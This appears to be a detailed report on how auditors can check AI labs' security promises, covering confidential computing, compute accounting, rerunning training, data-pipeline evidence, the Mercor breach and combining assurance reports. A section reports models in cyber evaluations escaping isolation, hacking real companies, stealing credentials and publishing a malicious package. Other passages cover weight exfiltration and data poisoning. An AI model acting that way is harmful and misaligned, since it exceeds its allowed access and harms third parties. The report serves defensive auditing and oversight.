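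Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of confidential computing. Customers of one Microsoft service can look up which versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Amazon designed its Nitro system to give its own operators no access to customers' machines. Outsiders find that hard to verify, so Amazon had a third party check it. An auditor who relies on that check is again relying on another firm's report.

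Physical attacks have weakened some of these guarantees, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities. The locks on L's cabinets at B would therefore still matter. RAND nevertheless strongly recommends confidential computing, where available, for weights that need either of RAND's two highest security levels.

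If L had used protected machines since January and saved their reports, its auditor could get much of the missing evidence from L, even though C refused. The auditor would check the reports and have an expert look for a way into the approved software.

### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) describes a design that would keep Claude's weights encrypted except where a machine has to use them. Anthropic wanted to put the sensitive work into a small program called a loader, because most of the software that serves Claude changes often and is therefore hard to audit. The loader would decrypt the weights, pass them to the accelerator and return encrypted results. It would run only code that several engineers had reviewed and a secure server had signed.

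A security chip measures the loader as it starts, and a separate key server releases the decryption key only if the measurements are right. Anthropic was also exploring arrangements in which other parties would check the code and run their own key servers. That would be valuable for an audit, because a lab could not quietly approve a new loader if an independent key server did not accept it.

But the design did not yet protect the weights from the cloud company. Sharing encrypted memory between the main processor and an accelerator was not well established, so Anthropic said it would rely on its computing providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Later that year, Anthropic and Habryka disagreed over whether the people who control the hypervisor and the building counted as "insiders". Anthropic described the work as early and did not promise to deploy it, so the paper is not evidence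 of how any provider ran Claude.

### Enclave trials by labs and evaluators

Enclaves can also help a lab and its evaluator keep secrets from each other. An evaluator who sends test questions to a lab's ordinary service reveals them to the lab, which might train on them, perhaps by accident. A lab that sends its model to the evaluator risks exposing the weights. If both put their material into an enclave, the test can run there without either side seeing the other's material.

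In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure. Each side first supplied a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and approved the code. After attestation services run by Nvidia and Microsoft checked the enclave's measurements, the enclave received the material over encrypted channels, ran the test and shut down.

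The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Nearly all of that time was spent agreeing on what to run; transferring the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial used stand-in material: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology data set. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect either organization's real secrets.

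*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a second trial, in which outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of questions.

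The code was harder to hide than the weights. An evaluator wants to know that the lab's program won't copy the questions and send them out, but the program may contain trade secrets. OpenMined's solution lets the lab black out parts of the code while the enclave confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data over a network. Google's code relied on too many proprietary components for this to work fully. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code.

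Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to reproduce its measurements. AVERI therefore had to trust Google as model owner, cloud company and checker of the evidence. The trial is good evidence that a lab and an evaluator can do this with real secrets, but much weaker evidence that L could keep its weights from C, because Google was already allowed to see the weights. The reports on both trials cite Nvidia's estimate that the protection slows a GPU by less than 5 percent, but neither includes its own measurement.

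### Compute accounting

Suppose L also promises that it has declared every large model it trained. Attestation can't confirm this, because a machine can run approved software for a project L never mentioned. The auditor can instead use compute accounting, which compares the computing power L had with the uses it declared.

L leases 100,000 chips from C for 90 days. Each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second, and L reports a utilization of 40 percent, meaning that useful calculations took up 40 percent of that maximum. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the cluster did about:

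100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

L declares one training run, for a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters (another word for weights) and 8 × 10^13 tokens of text, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The declared run therefore needed about:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 operations

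That leaves about 23 percent of the cluster's work unexplained, enough to train a second model of the same size on about 2.4 × 10^13 tokens. But the result depends heavily on the utilization figure.

| Actual utilization | Operations the cluster did | Share not explained by the declared run |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 2.4 × 10^26 | Almost none |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 | 12% |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 23% |
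| 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 31% |

A lab that wanted to hide a run could falsely report 31 percent. So the auditor needs C's measurements of how busy the chips were, and could compare them with the electricity that B supplied. C's bills are not enough, because contracts like Anthropic's can also charge for unused capacity.

The auditor also has to check the other inputs. Many AI chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the maximum depends on the format L used. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, so counting all the parameters would overstate the computing used in the declared run and could hide an undeclared one.

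A real gap may be innocent, because L might have used the computing power for failed runs, small experiments or answering customers' prompts. L should be able to produce records of these uses. A perfect match is also limited evidence, because it covers only the machines the auditor knows about. A lab that rents from several companies could run an undeclared job at one it left off the list. Brundage and colleagues say the non-public information auditors should see includes how a lab allocates its computing power. In January 2026 they judged that audits able to rule out serious deception by a lab were not yet feasible.

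### Computing providers as record keepers and verifiers

C could do more than answer an auditor's questions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing providers should have legal duties to help governments oversee AI. Providers would secure their customers' models, keep records of large computing jobs, verify what customers report about them, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. The paper compares these duties with banks' duty to check for money laundering and airlines' duty to verify passengers' identities.

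The argument rests partly on the billing records and basic technical data that providers already have on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from inference and to estimate how much computing it used. These records would not show what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To learn either, a provider would need the customer's code and data, or a form of confidential computing that let the customer prove such facts without exposing anything else.

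When the paper appeared, the US government was preparing to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this requirement to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has since described a similar system, in which developers would announce a large training run in advance and providers would check the announcement before supplying the computing power. Neither proposal binds C, and the information would go to governments or an international body, not to L's auditor. L could still ask for the same records in its contract.

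One objection is privacy, because even without seeing any code, C would have a record of when L trained its largest model and how much computing power it used. That would be useful to a competitor, and several cloud companies compete with the labs they supply. Heim and colleagues believe providers can do most of this checking while protecting customers' secrets, but they acknowledge that the methods need more research and that customers might disguise their computing jobs.

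The conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it, so they could lose money by reporting a violation. SpaceX owns a rival lab and might gain from reporting one. Some companies would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to them too, so that a company can't escape by calling its computing internal. That closes a loophole in the law, but Google's reports about itself still wouldn't be independent.

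L's auditor can partly address this by checking C's figures against records from a company with different interests, such as B's electricity readings. The UN board suggests meters that detect tampering and report power use or network traffic, although these can't show what the chips were calculating. C's records are also better evidence about L than about C. They might expose an undeclared training run by L, but an executive at C who ordered a theft could have them altered.

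### Rerunning parts of a training run

Even if the totals match, the machines may not have carried out the run that L declared. C could also have skipped some of the work or tampered with the model. A verifier can check for these problems by repeating parts of the training and comparing the results.

The best-known early version, Proof-of-Learning, dates from 2021. The trainer saved copies of the model at intervals and recorded the data used between them, and a verifier reran the training for some of the intervals. Other researchers later found ways to forge such records with less computation than honest training requires. A forger could also splice together pieces of different runs. Random checks would probably miss the few places where the pieces met, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends also running tests that need little computation on every piece.

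Newer experiments have tried to fix some of these problems. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) verifies fine-tuning, in which a customer pays a provider to adapt an existing model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) verifies the training of small networks. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to inference.

| Experiment | Size of the models | Honest work wrongly rejected | Extra computing |
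|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Up to 4 billion parameters, with only some of them trained | At most 0.43% of steps, or 1.1% of intervals after a change of data set | 14.3% when checking 5% of the run |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100,000 to 500,000 parameters | 0 to 4.4% of runs | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one training run |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 8 to 30 billion parameters | 1% of batches, a limit set in advance | None for the provider; the verifier reruns each sampled answer |

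In the fine-tuning experiment, the provider has to post hashes of its saved records before anyone chooses which intervals to check. A committee then reruns those intervals. Different GPUs round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest run never matches its rerun exactly. Su and colleagues measured how much honest runs differed in their gradients, the values that determine how training changes the weights, and rejected any result outside that range.

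The researchers altered 200 of 1,000 intervals in each test, for example by skipping a tenth of a batch of data or using less precise numbers than agreed. The check caught every altered interval. They also simulated a provider who knew the check's limits and tried to change particular answers without exceeding them, but none of those attacks worked. A version of the older Proof-of-Learning check missed every such attack on the language model when the saved copies were 2,000 steps apart.

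In experiments by Su and colleagues with no check in place, an attacker who tampered with training changed all ten targeted answers in each model, but the finished models' benchmark scores hardly moved. L therefore could not rely on testing the returned model to discover this kind of tampering.

Even with the low error rates, an honest provider can fail a whole audit, because the scheme pays the provider only if every sampled interval passes. If each honest interval has an independent 1.1 percent chance of rejection, an honest provider would fail a check of 25 intervals about 24 percent of the time. Customers would need to set new limits for each data set, or investigate a rejection before treating it as fraud.

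A dishonest provider who altered only one interval would have a 95 percent chance of escaping a check of 5 percent of the intervals. Su and colleagues address this by requiring the provider to put down a deposit, about $493 in their example, so that cheating loses money on average. That might deter a company that wants to save computing time, but it wouldn't deter a spy who wants to plant a hidden weakness in L's model.

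To calculate how many segments a verifier has to check, Nguyen and colleagues use the same arithmetic that applies to a random sample of C's records. The verifier needs to check 29 segments for a 95 percent chance of catching a run that is 10 percent fabricated, and 299 if 1 percent is fabricated. The trainer must commit to the whole record before it learns which segments the verifier will choose.

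Another experiment tested whether statistics about the training could replace repeating the calculations. The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, but only repeating the calculations caught a fabricated run that copied its figures from a genuine one. Most of the overhead in the table comes from the verifier's own complete training run, which serves as a reference. Repeating the sampled segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

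No lab could afford to repeat the full training run of its largest model just for comparison, and repeating even samples of it would be expensive. L's model in the accounting example has a million times as many parameters as the largest network in this experiment. Repeating 1 percent of its 90-day run would occupy all 100,000 chips for about 22 hours. The auditor would also need machines other than C's, since using C's would mean trusting C again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data center that both sides trust. It also suggests having individual chips record snapshots of the weights, which it estimates is one to five years away.

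### Checking which model gave an answer

Inference is easier to verify because the verifier can check one answer at a time. A provider might run a compressed version of a model to save money, or run the right model badly without knowing it. Anthropic, for example, disclosed a bug that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found it.

Karvonen and colleagues check a provider's output by repeating its token choices. A language model scores each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. If the provider uses random numbers that both sides can reproduce, a verifier with the same model should make nearly the same choices. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. The verifier can process a finished answer in a single pass, which is several times more efficient than generating it.

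With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly distinguished the proper model from one compressed to 4-bit numbers. It was less reliable at detecting small changes when the provider and the verifier used different hardware. For the largest model, it sometimes missed a slight increase in the randomness of the answers.

Cryptographers can also prove that a computer did a calculation correctly without anyone repeating it. This gives a stronger guarantee but is far too slow for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, plus about 23 days of preparation.

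The verifier needs a copy of the weights, so the public can use the method on open models but not on L's. L could use the method to check C, and L's auditor could watch or repeat the check at L.

The same comparison can help protect the model's weights. An intruder who controlled one of C's machines could hide pieces of the model in ordinary-looking answers and collect them from outside. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) shows that replaying the answers limits how much an intruder can send this way without detection. The comparison would not detect an administrator who copied the memory straight to a disk, because the answers would be unchanged.

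## Checking outsourced data work directly

L can use remote attestation to check what software C's machines are running, but it helps little at V, where people read L's tasks on ordinary screens and could photograph them. L's auditor has to track the data itself, from collection until V deletes it.

### Conditions and evidence at each stage

L can state a condition for each stage that an outsider could find to be false.

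| Stage | Condition L might state | Evidence an outsider can test | What the evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Every document came from an approved source whose license allows training. | Provenance records, which give each document's source, date and license | A licensor who did not own the material |
| Annotation | At least 95 percent of V's labels are right. | Other experts label a random sample again without seeing V's answers. | A few deliberately false labels |
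| Cleaning | The cleaning program removed personal data and changed nothing else. | The auditor reruns the program on the original files and compares the results. | Personal data that the program does not recognize |
| Transfer | L received exactly what V sent. | A signed manifest, which lists every file with its hash | Copies that somebody made on the way |
| Storage | Only people on L's list opened the files. | Access logs and planted marker records | A photograph of a screen |
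| Training | L trained the model only on files in the manifest. | Hashes of the data that the training program read | A training run that L did not declare |
| Deletion | V kept no copy after 30 days. | Deletion records, searches and destroyed encryption keys | A copy in a place nobody searched |

Provenance records are often poor. When Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative in 2023, they found that popular hosting sites listed no license for over 70 percent of them and often listed the wrong license for others. L's auditor should therefore trace a sample of documents back to the licensor instead of accepting the license stated on the file.

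A source can also change after L approves it. Some image collections are only lists of web addresses, so a downloader gets whatever is at those addresses that day. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection, by buying expired addresses for about $60. Checking each image against a hash would let the downloader reject any replacement, but it would also exclude images that a website had harmlessly resized.

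### A small hash tree

If V handles millions of tasks, it can combine their hashes into a tree, the structure that certificate logs use, and sign only the final hash, called the root. Real hashes are long, so this example uses two-digit numbers and an invented rule for combining them: multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits.

Suppose V has four tasks with the hashes 12, 45, 83 and 27.

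- Tasks 1 and 2: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which gives 51.
- Tasks 3 and 4: 3 × 83 + 7 × 27 = 438, which gives 38.
- Root: 3 × 51 + 7 × 38 = 419, which gives 19.

V signs the number 19 in January and sends it to L's auditor. In March somebody at V changes a label in task 3, and the task's hash becomes 84.

| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four tasks | 12, 45, 83, 27 | 12, 45, **84**, 27 |
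| Tasks 1 and 2 combined | 51 | 51 |
| Tasks 3 and 4 combined | 38 | **41** |
| Root | 19 | **40** |

The new root does not match the one the auditor holds, so V can't pass off the altered task as the original.

The auditor can also check one task without seeing the others. To prove that task 3 is unchanged, V hands over the task and the numbers 27 and 51. The auditor hashes the task, combines the result with 27 to get 38, and combines 51 with 38 to get 19. With two-digit hashes, a forger could easily try different wordings of task 3 until one gave the right root. SHA-256, a common hash, has 2^256 possible values, which makes that search impractical.

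The auditor has to get the root early and keep it somewhere V can't reach, because otherwise V could alter a task and rebuild the whole tree. The tree also doesn't show that the labels were right in January, since a worker could have entered a false label before V signed. If V left a task out from the start, the auditor would notice only by comparing V's total with L's own count.

### Access logs, markers and repeated labeling

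V could also send L a root for each day's access log. This would expose later edits to the log, but not accesses that V's software never recorded. The auditor can test for such omissions by opening a few files from a new account and checking that each access appears in the log.

Marker records are fake items that have no legitimate use outside V. L might plant a task that mentions an email address L has never used anywhere else. If a message arrives at that address, somebody has copied the task. L can plant a different address with each vendor to learn which one leaked. If no message arrives, that is much weaker evidence that the task wasn't copied, since a thief may have copied it and never written to the address.

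A marker can also show whether a model was trained on particular data. The auditor makes 1,000 random sentences of the same form, picks one at random, and puts it in the data that L has promised not to use. Afterward, the auditor measures how easily the model predicts each sentence. If the model wasn't trained on the planted sentence, that sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the easiest to predict. The test can miss prohibited training, because training on a sentence once may not make it noticeably easier to predict, or a data-cleaning program may remove the sentence before training.

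For annotation, the auditor needs to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose that V marks 90 percent of a model's answers as safe, and so does a second team. Even if both chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of the time. If they actually agree on 91 percent, they have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

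Statisticians call this number Cohen's kappa. Repeated labeling is a good way to find careless work but a poor way to find sabotage. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If L had 10 million documents and its auditor checked 10,000 of them at random, the sample would have only about a 22 percent chance of including any of the 250, and the auditor would still have to recognize a malicious document if one appeared.

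### Why inspection cannot prove deletion

An auditor can prove that V broke its promise by finding a task in V's database on day 31, but a search that finds nothing rules out only the places searched. V's systems could show no trace of the task even if an engineer took a copy home on day 12.

One narrow exception is a proof of erasure for small devices, which Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik described in 2010. A verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory, then asks for it back. A device that returns it all must have overwritten what was there. But the proof works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has and the device can't send its old contents elsewhere first. Neither condition holds for an annotation company with an internet connection.

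A more practical approach is for L to control the encryption keys. L encrypts each task with a separate key, V's software requests the key whenever a worker opens the task, and L destroys the key on day 30. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including copies in V's backups and any that L doesn't know about. L's auditor can test most of this at L. Destroying the key doesn't affect anything that a worker or the annotation tool saved in readable form.

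To check V's 30-day promise, L's auditor could start with the backup settings. If V makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 35 days, a task that V deletes on day 30 will still be in the previous night's backup until day 64. If the promise covers backups, the auditor can tell from these settings that it is false, without searching for any tasks.

If V fixes its backups, the auditor can search for old tasks. If the auditor searches for a random 60 on day 31 and finds none, up to 4.9 percent of the tasks, or 980 out of 20,000, could still remain at 95 percent confidence. Since L has kept a hash of every task, a program could search for all 20,000 instead, though it would recognize only exact copies. The auditor should repeat the search at T, whose software may keep whatever V's workers type into it. V should also state whether it trained any of its own models on the tasks, because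 deleting the files would not remove what such a model had learned.

After these checks, the auditor could report that V's database, V's backups and T's servers contained no exact copies of L's tasks after day 30, and that L had destroyed the keys, but could not rule out that a copy still existed.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 attackers stole data from Mercor, a company much like V that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free, open-source program that connects other software to AI models, so they did not have to start with Mercor or any lab.

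The wider campaign began on March 19 with Trivy, a tool for finding security flaws, and reached LiteLLM on March 24, according to a timeline by the security firm Datadog that TechInformed cites. The attackers used a LiteLLM maintainer's stolen login details to publish two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. They were discovered because a mistake in the malicious code crashed a user's computer. Data Phoenix reports that the attack might otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

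By April 2 Mercor had confirmed a breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It later confirmed in a notice filed with Massachusetts that the attacker had downloaded personal data. According to the security news site teiss, Mercor said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that the impact on customers' data was limited because many customers worked on their own platforms. These are Mercor's own claims, but the second is plausible because data that Mercor never stored couldn't be stolen from it. L could protect itself in the same way by having V's workers log in to a system that L runs.

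The larger figures come from the attackers and from lawsuits. The Next Web (2026) lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, along with the possible exposure of more than 40,000 people's names and Social Security numbers. It also attributes a total of four terabytes to Mercor's findings, but the three items add up to almost that amount, so the total may come from the attackers' list. The hacking group Lapsus$ separately posted samples that it said came from Mercor, including what looked like internal messages. Mercor declined to tell reporters whether the breach was connected to Lapsus$.

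Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later ended it after a security review. OpenAI said it was investigating. Anthropic had made no public comment when Compliance Hub reviewed the first lawsuits. The plaintiffs in one of those suits, filed on April 21, allege that Mercor had gathered recorded interviews and facial biometric data on one platform, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the case. If that is true, deleting the data earlier might have protected some of these people better than additional database security.

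### Delve's part in the chain

LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, the startup that DeepDelver accused of supplying fake evidence. The evidence that Mercor was also a Delve customer is weaker. It consists of one word in Bloomberg Law's summary of the allegations in a proposed class action, which describes Delve and LiteLLM as Mercor's vendors. An article on ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle about a suit against the same companies identifies Delve as the firm that certified Berrie AI, the maker of LiteLLM, and Data Phoenix also connects Delve to LiteLLM. None of the three mentions a report or certificate that Delve prepared for Mercor.

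An honest report on LiteLLM's maker could have helped if its auditor had tested how the company published new versions. The auditor might have found that a stolen login was enough to publish one, and the company might have added a second approval. But an auditor could also have given an honest clean opinion after testing only departing employees' access and a few dozen password settings. A report on 2025 also would not have covered March 2026. Mercor might never have asked for a report, because anyone can install open-source software without signing a contract.

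Mercor could have avoided both malicious versions by waiting a day before installing any new version, or by continuing to use an older version whose hash it had recorded. Comparing the new file's hash with the one on PyPI would not have helped, because the attackers published through the real account, so PyPI listed the malicious file's hash.

So even if every allegation against Delve is true, the breach is weak evidence that fake compliance reports cause break-ins. It is a stronger reason for L's auditor to ask V which outside software can access L's tasks and how quickly V installs updates.

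### Test environments that were open to the internet

In 2026, several tests of models' hacking skills took place in environments built by the contractor Irregular. The tests depended on the models having no internet access, which nobody had properly checked.

Anthropic found the problem after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken out of a different test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery notes that Irregular had no part in that case. Anthropic began searching its own records two days after the disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access and instructed it to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network.

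| Model | How it reached a real target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target shared its name with a real website. | In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the test mentioned a Python package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious one under that name on PyPI. | Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. |
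| An internal research model | It could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others. | It broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. |

Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the attack.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on August 4. Irregular had told OpenAI on July 29 that a model had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration that left internet access open. Meta reported that one of its models had breached a company during a test by Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute also had incidents that summer, but it had deliberately given the models internet access.

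Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to "human oversight" in the company's background check. It says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that ordinary monitoring tools struggle with such tests because a model hacking its assigned target already looks suspicious. This does make the logs hard to review, but it does not explain why nobody noticed that the connection was open.

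Irregular also traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario," which contradicts Anthropic's account of three incidents involving three different fictional scenarios. Anthropic's account is easier to check because it gives dates and numbers, and the company later released the full record of the Mythos 5 run. Irregular gave no total and no dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." For L's auditor, a statement like Irregular's would be a management representation.

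### The simple test

A tester could have exposed the false condition by starting the environment exactly as the model would receive it and trying, from inside, to load a page from an outside server. If the page loads, the environment can reach the internet. The tester should use a server they control, so that they can also check its log for a visit. They should also try several routes, including the public software registries, because a firewall may block one and leave another open.

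This would have been far more efficient than reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts from these evaluations, after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen transcripts, or 39 percent, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad run.

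Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. They should also monitor each run as it happens and confirm that the task is solvable, since a model that can't reach its assigned target may look for another. Prompts should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than that it has no access. Under the old wording, evidence of a real connection contradicted what the model had been told.

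Irregular could also have easily avoided the name clash by using addresses ending in ".example" or ".test," which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. These addresses would make a test look less realistic, so Irregular might prefer to use ordinary names and check each one just before a run.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, which loading a page would not have exposed. To look for such flaws, Anthropic wants testers to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and inside a second sealed environment.

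### Records for a later review

Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts from tests that had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering records for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further incident of similar severity. Because a search can miss transcripts, a reviewer needs a complete list of runs, including the environment each one used, before relying on a count of incidents.

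The reviewer also needs the environment's settings on the day, the result of the connection test, and a network log showing every outside address the model contacted. The log should come from equipment the model can't alter. The reviewer needs the written agreement between the lab and the tester too, because Anthropic attributed the open connection partly to a misunderstanding about whether the environment had internet access.

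The transcripts should include every prompt, command and result, along with the model's written reasoning, because researchers can't rerun the model from a point in the incident using only a summary. In July Anthropic took Claude's written reasoning largely at face value and concluded that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. By September it had withdrawn that conclusion as too strong, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

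Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, so it can check whether Anthropic's search missed any incidents.

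## Combining several reports into one conclusion

By October 2027, L's auditor has a folder of reports, letters and test results from several companies. L's customers want one answer about the promise that nobody at C can read L's model weights, but each document covers only part of it. The parts add up to the whole only if three things are true:

- Every claim the auditor relies on is true.
- Wherever a report depends on an assumption about another company, some other report or test confirms the assumption.
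- The claims together leave no way for the promise to fail.

The clean SOC 2 reports on L, C and B did not cover the cabinets or the machines' memory, and they did not confirm that C maintained its list of permitted visitors.

Reports can also support each other's assumptions in a circle. Suppose C's auditor concludes that only approved administrators can log in, assuming that B keeps strangers away from the machines. B's auditor concludes that B admits only people on C's list, assuming that nobody can tamper with the list. If C stores the list on a machine in B's building, an intruder who gets in once can add their own name and keep coming back. Each assumption matches a claim in the other report, but both claims could be false. L's auditor needs evidence from outside the circle, such as a copy of the list that L keeps.

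### How a modular safety case records assumptions

Engineers in industries such as aviation and rail keep track of these links in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. For a large system, they often divide the case into modules that different teams or companies write. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, one module can rely on a claim that another module supports. A "contract" between the modules records which claim in one meets which need in the other. If a supplier changes its module, the other teams and companies can use the contract to find the claims they must recheck.

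L's auditor doesn't have to use this notation but could borrow the idea and write a record like this for each report:

| Entry | Example from C's module |
|---|---|
| Claim offered to other modules | C removes an administrator's access within a day of the administrator leaving. |
| Evidence | C's auditor checked 25 departures. |
| Where and when it applies | L's leased cluster, January 1 to June 30, 2027 |
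| Assumption about another company | B admits only people on C's list. |
| Where to find the confirmation | B's module, test of the building entrance |
| Open doubt | Former administrators might know the password to a shared account. |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a related notation to an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It uses a "side-claim" to justify splitting a claim into smaller ones. L's argument would need a side-claim that people at C could reach the weights only through storage, a login, the memory or the cabinets. Writing this down might help the auditor think of another route, such as a snapshot that C takes of an entire running machine.

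The notation also includes doubts about a claim, called defeaters. If nobody can settle a doubt, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. One unanswered question about the memory of C's machines would leave L's whole promise unsupported, however good the other reports were.

### Five claims at 95 percent

Suppose L's promise depends on five claims, and L's auditor is 95 percent confident in each. If the claims fail independently, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent.

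If an auditor is 95 percent confident in each of five claims but doesn't know how their failures are related, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. It is 75 percent if no two claims can fail together, because the five 5 percent chances of failure then add up to 25 percent. It is 95 percent if the claims can only fail together, because the chance of any failure is still 5 percent.

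| Confidence in the five claims | All five true, if failures are independent | All five true, if nothing is known about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| All at 95% | 77% | 75–95% |
| Four at 95%, one at 99% | 81% | 79–95% |
| Four at 95%, one at 70% | 57% | 50–70% |

The auditor gains most by working on the weakest claim. When the claims are independent, raising one from 70 to 95 percent adds 20 points to the total, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent adds only about 3. For L, one good test of the memory protection would help much more than another month of checking the encryption of stored copies.

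To reach 95 percent overall, the auditor would need about 99 percent confidence in each of the five claims. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a small piece of their safety case with seven uncertain parts, and found that each part needed about 99.3 percent. They thought this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and the full safety case would have many more parts. With less optimistic figures, such as 60 percent for detecting every new kind of attack within a day, confidence in the same piece was only 20 percent if failures were independent. The lower limit was zero. This limit holds however the failures are related, although Barrett and colleagues say it assumes independence.

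It is also unclear where the 95 percent would come from. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking language models to play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and revising expert estimates. That would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but they could still be wrong. The exercise may be more useful for finding the weakest claim than for producing a number to publish.

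### When reports share an auditor, a tool or a chip

A single cause can make several claims false. If one firm audited both C and B and fabricated its tests, neither report can be relied on. A flaw in a chip could defeat both the memory protection and the check that L's jobs run on approved machines. Barrett and colleagues give more ordinary examples, such as several safety measures that depend on the same budget or team.

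Suppose there is a 3 percent chance of a shared fault that would make all five claims false. Each claim can also fail separately, and the auditor's confidence in each is still 95 percent. The chance that all five are true is then:

0.97 × (0.95 / 0.97)^5 ≈ 0.87

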